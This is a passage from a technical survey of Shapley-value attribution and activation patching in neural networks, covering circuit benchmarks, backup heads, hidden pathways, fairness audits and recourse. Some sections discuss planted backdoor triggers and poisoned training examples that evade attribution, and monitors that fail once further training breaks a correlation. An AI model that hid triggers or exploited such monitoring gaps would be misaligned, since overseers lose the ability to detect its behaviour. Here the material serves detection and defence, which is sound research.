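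The same dependence affects benchmarks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores circuits by how closely they reproduce a model's behaviour under counterfactual ablation. On the name task in GPT-2, a fast gradient-based search had an error of 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the counterfactual search resembles the test. They also measured how well each search identified the connections of a known circuit in a model trained to contain it. Counterfactual ablation did slightly worse there, scoring 0.73 against 0.77 for optimal and 0.78 for mean ablation, where 1 is perfect. Its large advantage in GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that it identifies circuits more accurately.

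A separate argument for counterfactual ablation is that it sets a component only to values the component would actually produce. Zero or an average may be a value the component never produces, and even realistic values can be inconsistent with each other when they come from different inputs.

Some conclusions hold even when the rule for replacing removed components changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models with two to four billion parameters, then measured how much accuracy on each task fell when they ablated its own circuit or another task's. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks found by one method, a task's own circuit was hardly more important to it than the others. Ablating it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit under zero ablation, and by 1.6 points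 more under mean ablation. Across all pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two rules had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the circuits were found.

Li and Subramani's result is compatible with Miller and colleagues' findings. Li and Subramani kept each circuit fixed and compared patterns of damage, and the correlation can be high even if one replacement rule consistently does more damage than the other. They also removed the circuit and kept the rest of the network, so the replacement values affected only a small part of the model. Miller and colleagues replaced nearly everything except the circuit, which gives the replacement values far more influence. Shapley values average over both situations. In a model with 144 heads, half of the weight falls on coalitions in which at least half of the other heads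 are absent, so zero and mean ablation may produce different Shapley values even if they agree when one small circuit is removed.

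## Joint effects and unnatural activations inside networks

An ablation rule specifies what replaces a removed component, but two problems remain. A component's effect can depend on which other components are intact, and an average over coalitions does not show how. Ablation can also put the network into a state that no input would produce, and the network's behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

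### Either head or both

Suppose a network uses two attention heads, A and B, to answer a question, and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one version, the network needs only one of them, and either will do. In another, it needs both. In a third, each head adds 0.5 to the score whatever the other does. A and B each get a Shapley value of 0.5 in all three cases.

| Network | Loss from removing one head | Gain from restoring one head when both are absent | Shapley credit of each head | Interaction |
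|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both heads are needed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The heads add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With two players, the Shapley value is the average of the loss and the gain, so it is 0.5 in every row. As with duplicate training examples, it gives credit to both heads in the first network, where leave-one-out gives none. But to switch the behaviour off, an engineer has to remove both heads in the first network and only one in the second, and the Shapley values don't distinguish these two cases.

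The last column does. It is $v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)$, or how much more the heads achieve together than separately. With more players, the *Shapley interaction index* averages this difference over coalitions of the others:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

*Faith-Shap* (2022) credits Grabisch and Roubens with proving that the Shapley interaction index is the only index that reduces to the Shapley value for single players and meets a set of axioms much like Shapley's. However, its scores do not satisfy efficiency. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposes an index that does, and it is also defined as an average over random orders.

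Pair scores can mislead when three players interact. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. If absent inputs are replaced by coin flips and the model's output is 1, the full coalition is worth 1 and every smaller coalition is worth 1/2. No pair changes the value without the third input, yet the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/4. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the pairs zero and the trio 1/2 when computed up to groups of three, but gives each pair 1/6 when computed only up to pairs. Detecting the three-way interaction therefore requires scoring larger groups, and a model with 144 heads has 487,344 trios, compared with 10,296 pairs.

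Aghilar and colleagues prefer to give each player three numbers. The first is its smallest marginal contribution to any coalition. The second, redundancy, is its contribution when alone minus that smallest contribution. The third, synergy, is its largest marginal contribution minus its contribution when alone. A head in the either-suffices network gets 0, 1 and 0, and a head in the both-needed network gets 0, 0 and 1.

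They computed these numbers for ten heads of GPT-2 small on the name task from the previous section, using mean ablation and all 1,024 coalitions. One of the *name movers*, the heads that copy the right name to the output, lowered the score by 0.24 on its own but raised it by 0.78 in its best coalition. A single unusual coalition can determine a minimum or a maximum, so the three numbers do not show which kind of contribution is typical.

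*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds both patterns from the table in a real circuit, the one for the name task, along with connections whose effects add up. Where the network needed both signals, they almost always came from components with different functions. Connections where either signal was enough usually joined functions in nearby layers.

### Removing a head and restoring it

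*Activation patching* includes counterfactual ablation and its reverse. Researchers can start from the original prompt and corrupt one head, which gives the loss in the table, or start from the altered prompt and restore one head, which gives the gain. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two results differ by exactly the interaction between the head and the rest of the network.

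Restoring one name mover in GPT-2 small raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.58, more than restoring any other head, but removing it lowered the preference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth. The preference is the difference between the two names' *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Across all heads, the rankings from restoring and removing had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered prompt only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it repeated no name. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with no repeated name was 0.15.

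A larger change in the prompt can produce a larger interaction, because the interaction cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how far the head's output moves, how far the signals that bypass the head move, and how strongly the later layers curve between the original and replacement values. If those layers are linear over that range, there is no interaction.

Whole groups of heads interact too. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the preference for the right name by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since removing them then costs 1.44. When the circuit is gone they do harm, and removing them gains 1.08. With the circuit and the remaining heads as two players, the remaining heads have a Shapley value of

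$$\tfrac12(1.44)+\tfrac12(-1.08)=0.18.$$

Someone who saw only the 0.18 would take these heads to be nearly irrelevant.

### Finding backup heads

Redundancy complicates experiments that disable parts of a network, because other parts can compensate. In GPT-2 small, three name-mover heads normally supply the answer, and earlier research documented eight *backup* heads that can take over from them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that zeroing the three name movers reduced the preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29.

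They prove that a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone may not distinguish a backup from a useless head. In their proof, the output depends on

$$q+(1-q)\,b,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary heads are intact and $b$ is 1 if the backup is intact, and each is otherwise 0. As long as $q=1$, the result is 1 whatever the backup does, so the backup looks just like a head that is connected to nothing. This is the either-suffices network again. A Shapley value would detect the backup, giving it half of the credit, but would give the primary heads the other half and so would not show which of them normally does the work.

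CoAx, a method from Gong and colleagues, ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the name movers, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. They measured its success by the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Replacement for an ablated head | AUC, single ablation | AUC, growth after removing the name movers |
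|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random draw from a normal distribution | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The ablation rule considerably affects single ablation, but even single ablation's best result is far below the worst result for growth. Comparing heads' effects before and after the removal is essential. With zero ablation, ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave an AUC of 0.758, because heads that were important all along also ranked high. The choice of which heads to remove first also matters. Gong and colleagues tried 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the model about as much, and the AUC averaged 0.40.

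These AUCs make the problem look closer to solved than it is. Only four of the eight documented backups were among CoAx's top eight heads, and the analyst must already know the primary heads. A method without ablation, which looks for heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers, reached 0.93. An intervention on CoAx's top eight heads provides better evidence for the method. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held these eight at their outputs from the intact network so that they could not compensate. The preference for the right name fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 on average for random heads. In tests on other groups of heads, CoAx scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

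The documented backups may not all be backups in the same sense. Four of them behave much like name movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of these four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. Another behaved more like a backup, with its effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated. These results are not directly comparable with CoAx's, because they come from activation patching instead of zero ablation, but they raise doubts about using the eight labels as ground truth.

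### What patching one site can miss

Most circuit studies patch one site at a time and then combine the results. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines which mechanisms such experiments cannot distinguish.

Suppose head A has output $a$ and feeds head B, whose output $b$ normally equals $a$. Both are 0 on the original prompt. Under one hypothesis the final output is $a+b$, and under another it is $a+b+a(b-a)$. Patching A changes both heads' outputs equally, so $b-a=0$, and patching B leaves $a=0$. The extra term is therefore zero in every single-site experiment, whatever value the researcher uses. But if the researcher sets $a=1$ and $b=2$ together, the first hypothesis predicts 3 and the second predicts 4.

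With two sites and a linear connection like this one, a cubic polynomial has ten coefficients, and single-site patching determines only seven combinations of them, so three of the ten dimensions, or 30 percent, remain unknown. With five sites, 40 of the 56 dimensions, or 71 percent, remain unknown. Other kinds of connection leave less unknown. If the signal passes through a softmax, the function that attention heads use to weight words, no polynomial term is completely hidden in the idealised two-site case.

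In 185 runs on three trained networks (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B), no cubic term was completely undetectable by single-site patching. Kadu and colleagues used the recorded activations to calculate which interaction would be hardest to detect with single-site patching. In 171 runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger when they patched both sites together than when they patched one at a time. In 180 runs, this ratio was higher than the ratios for 95 percent of randomly chosen interactions. These results show how detectable such an interaction would be, but not whether the models contain one.

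They tested for an interaction directly, using pairs of heads from the name-task circuit. The first head in each pair normally steers the second, a name mover, away from the repeated name. They ran all four combinations of changed and unchanged outputs and computed the interaction as in the first table. In GPT-2 small, it was typically 2.6 percent of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest value in a typical run was 17 percent. On 24 new prompts, the interaction again met the size limits they had registered in advance. They still call the result exploratory, because the interactions between control heads were mostly too close to numerical noise for a comparison.

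This small interaction is compatible with the large ones that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured. Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output in each run, which blocked the main way the earlier head influences it, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads respond to the change. The size of an interaction therefore depends on what the researcher holds fixed as well as on which heads are involved.

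Shapley values by definition require joint interventions, which can produce states that single-site patching cannot. But setting $a=1$ and $b=2$ creates a combination the network would never produce, because B normally copies A.

### Activations outside the natural range

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses geometry to explain why interventions easily create unnatural states. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Some swaps will have this effect for any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found departures from the natural distribution in three widely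 used methods, including *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns what part of a layer's activity to swap between inputs.

A departure from natural activations can be harmless. If later layers depend only on the sign of a signal, changing its value from 3 to 1 doesn't affect them, even if 1 never occurs alongside the rest of the activity. The change harms an explanation when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

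Grant and colleagues construct a small network that answers A if any of three units is active and B otherwise. The third unit's activity is

$$\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

Suppose natural inputs of class A have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit in a later layer is inactive for all four. A researcher adds class A's mean activations minus class B's, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activations of the first class B input, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network switches its answer to A, as the researcher hoped. But the only active unit in the later layer is now the third, with an activation of 0.5, and no natural input of class A activates that unit.

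Whether this is a problem depends on the researcher's claim. The experiment shows that adding the difference can change the answer, but not that the network normally distinguishes the classes this way. The intervention may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal of 0.8 doesn't change the answer for natural inputs. After the intervention, the same signal makes the network give a third answer, C.

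One remedy is to penalise departures from natural activations while learning which activity to swap. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

### Testing detectors on planted pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which interventions worked for the wrong reason. To identify these cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. If an intervention produced the expected answer and switching the pathways off changed that answer, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on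 two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and matching a verb to its subject.

The obvious warning sign, an altered activation's distance from natural ones, failed to flag successes that used the wrong mechanism. For two standard distance measures, the AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. An AUC below 0.5 means that wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger change.

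Their own test limits each neuron further down the network to the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. That is close to what the test was designed to detect, so a harder version matters more, in which every neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unnatural. The AUC then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the activity towards similar natural activity before applying the test raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases, but it remained at chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

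Methods that search for effective interventions were especially prone to using planted pathways. When DAS learned on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. Finding an intervention that changes the answer is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the model's normal mechanism.

Liu and Chen found almost no sign of hidden pathways when they used standard interventions on unmodified models. At most 0.8 percent of successes depended on out-of-range neurons. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the direction DAS normally finds, where about 30 percent of successes on verb agreement looked suspicious. The low rate elsewhere is only partial evidence against hidden pathways. On planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when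 individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6 percent when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

### How far the parallel with unrealistic inputs goes

These in-range pathways are the equivalent, inside a network, of the 25-square-metre flat with eight rooms. An optimiser can exploit them much as a dishonest developer can exploit unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld's defence of interventional attributions also applies here, but only when the goal is to learn what the later layers would do with any activation, rather than to explain how the network handles real prompts.

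The parallel does not extend to causal knowledge, because a network's wiring is a causal graph that researchers know exactly. They can change one head, let every later component recompute or hold some fixed, and observe the result without assuming anything about causes. They can also trace an unusual activation through the later layers, as Liu and Chen's test does, to see whether the answer depends on it.

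Which activations are natural depends on the prompts as well as the graph, so they can't be identified from the graph alone. Liu and Chen estimated natural ranges from the same templates they used for their interventions, and other text might have given wider ranges. Knowing the graph is also not enough to determine which of many possible routes the network uses on ordinary text.

Engineers do run networks with some heads pruned, whereas no applicant can be 35 years old and have the life stage "older". Unnatural states are harder to justify when a researcher is studying the intact network, but they are sometimes unavoidable, because no natural prompt can separate the effects of A and B if B always copies A.

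## Which formulation answers which safety question

To choose a value function for a safety check, an analyst first has to decide what the credits should establish. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, approach this by asking what a credit of zero should mean. A zero suggests that a feature is irrelevant, but the word has several meanings, and they define five:

- Functional: the model's output never changes when this feature changes and the others stay fixed.
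- Marginal: on its own, the feature carries no information about the outcome.
- Conditional: the feature carries no information beyond what the other features carry.
- Risk-based: the best model of a given type predicts equally well without the feature.
- Causal: setting the feature in the world leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged.

The outcome can be a real event or a model's output. In the running example, the model is $f(x)=x_1$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. If the outcome is the model's output, $x_2$ is irrelevant in the functional and conditional senses, because $x_1$ alone determines the output. It is relevant in the marginal sense, and in the causal sense only if it influences $x_1$.

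### What a zero rules out

Raskutti and colleagues give examples in which the meanings conflict.

| Set-up | Why the feature is irrelevant | Why it is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| $Y$ is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads | One coin alone carries no information about $Y$ | Once the other coin is known, it determines $Y$ |
| Two features are identical, and the model outputs their average | Neither adds information to the other | Altering one of them changes the output |
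| $x_2=x_1^2$ and $Y=x_2$ | $x_2$ adds no information to $x_1$ | A linear model predicts worse without $x_2$ |
| $x$ causes $m$, and $m$ causes $Y$ | $x$ adds no information once $m$ is known | Setting $x$ changes $Y$ |

Some of the meanings coincide under extra assumptions. For instance, if an experimenter assigns a feature at random, it is irrelevant in the marginal sense exactly when it is irrelevant in the causal sense.

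The null player axiom gives zero credit to any feature that never changes $v$, but a feature that does change $v$ can still get zero credit if its contributions cancel. In a regression model from Létoffé and colleagues, two independent binary features are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it is 1.5 if $x_2=1$ and −0.5 if $x_2=0$. At the input (1, 1), changing $x_1$ raises the output from 1 to 1.5, and changing $x_2$ has no effect. But $x_1$ gets zero credit because it adds 0.25 to $v$ if it joins first and subtracts 0.25 if it joins second, while $x_2$ gets 0.25. Contributions also cancel in the classifier with classes −5, 1 and 3, but the outputs here are numerical, so averaging class labels isn't the cause.

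A feature can also get credit when the model doesn't need it. Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten kinds of data, each with six features of interest and twelve noise features. One kind contained chains of three features in which only the last directly affects the outcome. SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's predictive accuracy among its features, credited the earlier features because they are useful in coalitions that lack the last one. It did worse than any other method on these chains. MinShap, which uses a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average, gave the earlier features no credit. But on data where features matter only in combination, MinShap gave every feature zero, because each contributes nothing without the others it combines with.

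### Does the model use this input?

An engineer who suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's watermark is asking about functional relevance. The interventional value function suits this question because, unlike the observational one, it never credits a feature the model doesn't use.

A zero is harder to interpret. Analysts often average the absolute credits over a data set and discard features with low averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a model can depend on a feature whose interventional credit is zero for every real case. A small example illustrates the problem. Suppose the data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers, and the model is

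$$f(x)=x_1+2x_2-2x_1x_2.$$

Changing $x_1$ alone raises the output by 1 at both inputs, yet the interventional credit of $x_1$ is zero at both. The calculation uses the model's outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), inputs that never occur, and these outputs happen to cancel the effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the credits. The shuffled data then include all four combinations, and the average absolute credit of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 0.25. They prove that if a feature's exact credits are zero for every combination of observed values, the model does not use the feature on any of those combinations. A related guarantee holds for Kernel SHAP on shuffled data, however poorly it approximates the exact values. Shuffling can create unrealistic inputs, which is useful here because the engineer wants to know what the model does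 with any input.

Shuffling cannot reveal every *hidden trigger*, a rare input pattern that switches a model to different behaviour. Suppose a model behaves normally unless a certain field is 1, and the field is 0 in all the available data. A shuffled column of zeros still contains only zeros, so the field gets no credit. If the trigger is an unusual combination of ordinary values, shuffling may produce it, but a pattern across ten evenly split binary features would appear in only about one row in a thousand. An investigator needs a separate search to find an input that contains the trigger. An interventional attribution that compares this input with normal ones can then help to locate the trigger within it.

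### Does the output reveal a protected attribute?

Raskutti and colleagues interpret several fairness criteria as demands that a protected attribute, such as sex or race, be irrelevant in a particular sense.

| Criterion | What it requires | Kind of irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decisions are independent of the attribute | Marginal |
| Equalised odds | Decisions are independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome | Conditional |
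| Equality of opportunity | The same, but only among people whose true outcome is positive | Conditional |
| Proxy fairness | No feature carries unique information about the attribute | Conditional |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar decisions | Functional |
| Counterfactual fairness | Setting the attribute in the world does not change decisions | Causal |

Raskutti and colleagues translate individual fairness as a zero rate of change with respect to the attribute. The match is loose, because a model that ignores the attribute can still treat two similar people very differently.

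Now let $x_2$ in the running example be a protected attribute, such as age on a standardised scale. Its interventional credit of 0 and its observational credit of 0.4 are both correct. The zero shows that the model does not use age, while the 0.4 reflects how much age reveals about the output. This model violates demographic parity, so a lender who reports only the zero has not shown that its decisions are independent of age. The 0.4 alone does not show that the model uses age either.

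The observational value function is better suited to questions about proxies, provided that the attribute counts as a player. None of the usual value functions corresponds to equalised odds, which compares people with the same true outcome. An auditor could get closer by computing observational credits separately for people who repaid their loans and people who defaulted.

Decisions may depend on the attribute even when both credits are zero. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which $x_1$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and $x_2=x_1^2$ divides people into two groups. With the model $f(x)=x_1$, people in the first group score −1 or 1 and people in the second score −2 or 2. Both groups average zero, so $x_2$ gets zero credit for everyone under both formulations. But if a lender approves scores above 1.5, it approves half of the second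 group and nobody in the first. These value functions depend only on averages, so they don't capture the difference in spread between the groups. In this case, explaining the approval decision instead of the score reveals the dependence, giving $x_2$ an observational credit of 0.125 in the second group and −0.125 in the first.

Mougan and colleagues propose a test in which they train a second classifier, the *inspector*, to predict a person's group from the credits of all the other features. If it succeeds, they conclude that the model treats the groups differently. Ferrara's *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reprints the study with a comparison of this test and one that uses only the model's predictions. For distinguishing Asian from mixed-race people in a data set on mobility, the inspector's AUC was 0.75 with the credits and 0.51 with the predictions,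 where 0.5 is chance. The credits differed between the two groups even though the model's predictions were nearly the same.

"Unequal treatment" is too strong a name for this finding. For example, in the model $f=x_1+x_2$, $x_1$ might average 2 in one group and −2 in the other, while $x_2$ does the reverse. The model applies the same formula to everyone, and it meets demographic parity if its predictions have the same distribution in both groups. The inspector would still identify the groups easily, because their inputs differ. The test is useful for finding differences that cancel out in the predictions, but an auditor then has to establish whether they are objectionable.

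The result of an audit may also depend on which of several equally good models a developer trained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two strongly correlated features with equal effects on the outcome. For any model that gives the first feature more credit, there is an equally accurate one that gives the second more. In the paper's simulations, the ranking of the two features flipped in about half of the comparisons, whatever the correlation. The paper argues that observational credits have the same weakness, but its experiments used only an approximation from the standard SHAP software. If one of the two features is a proxy for race, an audit of a single model is a poor guide to what retraining would produce, though it can still be accurate for the model the lender uses.

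The choice of background matters too. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) explained scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. It compared people with others in the same age range who had prior offences but below-median risk scores. With interventional credits, this comparison gave more evidence of racial bias than the usual background. The paper describes the interventional version as the most relevant for audits. That is reasonable for detecting direct use of race, but less so for detecting proxies.

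### Would changing the attribute change the decision?

Counterfactual fairness concerns what would happen if a protected attribute were different and its effects spread to other features. Assessing it requires the causal value function and a causal graph. In the running example, the causal credit of $x_2$ is 0.4 if it causes $x_1$ and 0 if the two only share a cause, whereas the observational credit is 0.4 in both cases.

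Raskutti and colleagues define counterfactual fairness for a whole population, requiring the distribution of decisions to stay the same whichever value of the protected attribute everyone is given. This is weaker than requiring each person's decision to stay the same. Suppose a model approves an applicant when exactly one of two independent binary features equals 1. One feature is the protected attribute, and each feature equals 1 for half of all applicants. Changing the protected attribute reverses every decision, but the approval rate stays at 50 percent, so the population test shows no effect. The causal Shapley value detects the effect, crediting the attribute with 0.25 for an approved applicant, because it also includes the result of setting both features together.

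The same example exposes an inconsistency in *Null importance*. The paper lists the features in simulated data of this kind as causally relevant, but they are irrelevant by its own definition, because setting any one of them leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. An auditor who wants to protect individuals should compare each person's decision before and after a feature is changed. This requires a more detailed causal model that also predicts how each person's other features would respond.

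### What should an applicant change?

A rejected applicant may see a positive attribution for income and infer that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can fail to improve on guessing.

Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone. Near one applicant's income, the first lender's score rises with income and the second's falls. Both lenders give her a score of 60, and both have an average score of 50, which is possible because their scoring rules can also differ at incomes far from hers. Since income is the only feature, efficiency fixes its credit at 60 − 50 = 10 for both lenders, so she cannot tell from the credit whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score.

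The theorem extends this to many features. It covers every attribution method whose credits add up to the difference between the output and its average, and in which each feature's credit depends only on its own function when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Interventional Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also requires background data that include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a family of possible models flexible enough to include suitable piecewise linear functions, as families of neural networks usually are.

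The proof fixes any behaviour near the input, then adjusts the model further away until the credit reaches any chosen number. Models that behave in opposite ways near the input can therefore have the same credit. Whatever rule an applicant uses to turn the credit into a guess,

$$\text{worst-case chance of recognising a rise}+\text{worst-case chance of recognising a fall}\le 1.$$

A coin toss also achieves 1. The theorem does not apply directly to observational credits when features are correlated, because an unused feature can then get credit, which violates the second property. But observational credits also fail in the two-lender example, because it has only one feature and so no correlation between features.

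This result covers the worst case, which knowing more about the model can avoid. In a linear model, for example, the interventional credit is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, so dividing it by the feature's distance from the average gives the exact effect of a one-unit change. To test the methods in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image. They moved individual features by up to 10 percent of their range and recorded whether increasing or decreasing a feature gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting these results in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

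The test of direction was partly unfair to SHAP. It used the rule that raising a feature helps if its credit exceeds some threshold, regardless of whether the feature is above or below average. In a linear model where more income always helps, someone with a below-average income has a negative credit for income, so a threshold of zero would wrongly imply that she should earn less. The experiment shows that this common reading of SHAP is unreliable, but a better rule might have extracted more information from the credits.

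A direct test is often simpler. If a feature can move by up to $\delta$ and the output never changes faster than $L$ times the input, then $n$ random queries detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and they never report an effect that isn't there. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give a 92 percent chance of detection. The cost rises steeply when features must move together, to roughly 20,000 queries for ten features, according to Bilodeau and colleagues.

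Gradients take even less compute, but they describe only the effect of very small changes. In a test by Raskutti and colleagues on images of the digit 0, the gradients were nearly zero for confidently classified images, even though the network depends on the pixels.

The same reasoning applies to other decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Dropping a criterion and recomputing the benefit would test this directly.

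To advise an applicant, the analyst should therefore propose a change, work out how it would affect her other features, and run the model on the new profile. The second step still requires causal knowledge, because paying off a debt may also reduce her savings. Attribution can help afterwards by dividing the difference in output between her current profile and the new one among the features that changed, as *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) does.

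### Which examples should be inspected, removed or paid for?

Removing a training example and retraining the model corresponds to the risk-based meaning of irrelevance. Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of a single deletion. For several deletions, the developer should retrain without the whole group, because duplicates can hide each other's effect when removed one at a time.

Inspection has a different aim. Data Shapley is better suited to finding mislabelled examples, which tend to do harm whatever other examples are present.

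Ordinary test accuracy is a poor utility function for finding examples that an attacker planted to install a hidden trigger. If the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent, these examples barely affect accuracy and get values near zero. The utility function has to include inputs that contain the trigger, so the developer must already know or suspect what the trigger is.

Payment is the use closest to Shapley's original problem, because there is a total to divide. Data Shapley is suitable for dividing payment if the players are people who agree on the utility function beforehand. If some of the data is copied, the asymmetric version is suitable.

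### Which components should be repaired or monitored?

Raskutti and colleagues suggest extending their framework to attention heads and other learned components. They warn that a component can be irrelevant under one value function but not under another. The difference between repair and monitoring illustrates this. Suppose head A produces a signal that makes a language model give dangerous instructions, and head B copies the signal, but later layers ignore B's output.

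To repair the model, an engineer needs to know what happens when a component is switched off. Ablation correctly gives B no credit, as the interventional value function does for $x_2$. The replacement value should be the one the repaired network will use. For example, Ghorbani and Zou held the harmful filters in a face classifier at their average outputs. Shapley values can suggest candidates for removal, but the engineer should test the network with the whole chosen set removed, because backup components may take over.

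Monitoring the model requires only a component whose activity predicts the behaviour. Head B is as informative as head A, so an observational value function would rightly credit both. The Shapley value divides the credit between them, although monitoring requires only one. Further training could break the link between the heads, and a monitor on B would then fail even if A's effect on the output had not changed. When two components are equally informative, it is safer to monitor the one that also affects the behaviour.

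### Questions and value functions

The table summarises these matches. For some questions, the best choice is a direct test with no Shapley value at all.

| Question | Value function or test | Main assumption | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use this input? | Interventional, with shuffled columns | Behaviour on artificial inputs is of interest | The data lack the trigger value |
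| Does the output reveal a protected attribute? | Observational, with the attribute as a player | The conditional estimates are accurate | Groups with equal averages may still get different decisions |
| Would changing the attribute in the world change the output? | Causal | The causal graph is correct | A wrong arrow changes the credits |
| What should an applicant change? | Run the model on the proposed profile | The profile includes the change's further effects | The applicant cannot make the change |
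| Which examples may be mislabelled? | Data Shapley | The validation labels are reliable | A substitute learner may value data differently |
| What would deleting these examples do? | Retrain without the whole group | Training is otherwise the same | Random variation between training runs hides small effects |
| How should contributors share a payment? | Data Shapley, with people as players | Contributors accept the utility function | Another reasonable utility gives other payouts |
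| Which components should be switched off? | Ablation with the replacement used in the repair | The test inputs resemble those in use | Backup components compensate |
| Which components should be monitored? | Observational, based on natural activations | Labelled examples of the behaviour exist | Further training breaks the correlation |

### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that explain individual predictions by dividing credit among features.

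| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training data, and the exact output that the credits explain |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any grouping, rescaling or smoothing of the credits |
| 3 | The baseline or background data |
| 4 | The value function, or how the method alters inputs |
| 5 | The path between baseline and input, or the way of sampling coalitions |
| 6 | Which axioms the method satisfies and which it does not |
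| 7 | The amount of sampling, the random seeds and the uncertainty |
| 8 | Whether the credits change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised |
| 9 | At least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability |
| 10 | Known failures that could affect this application |

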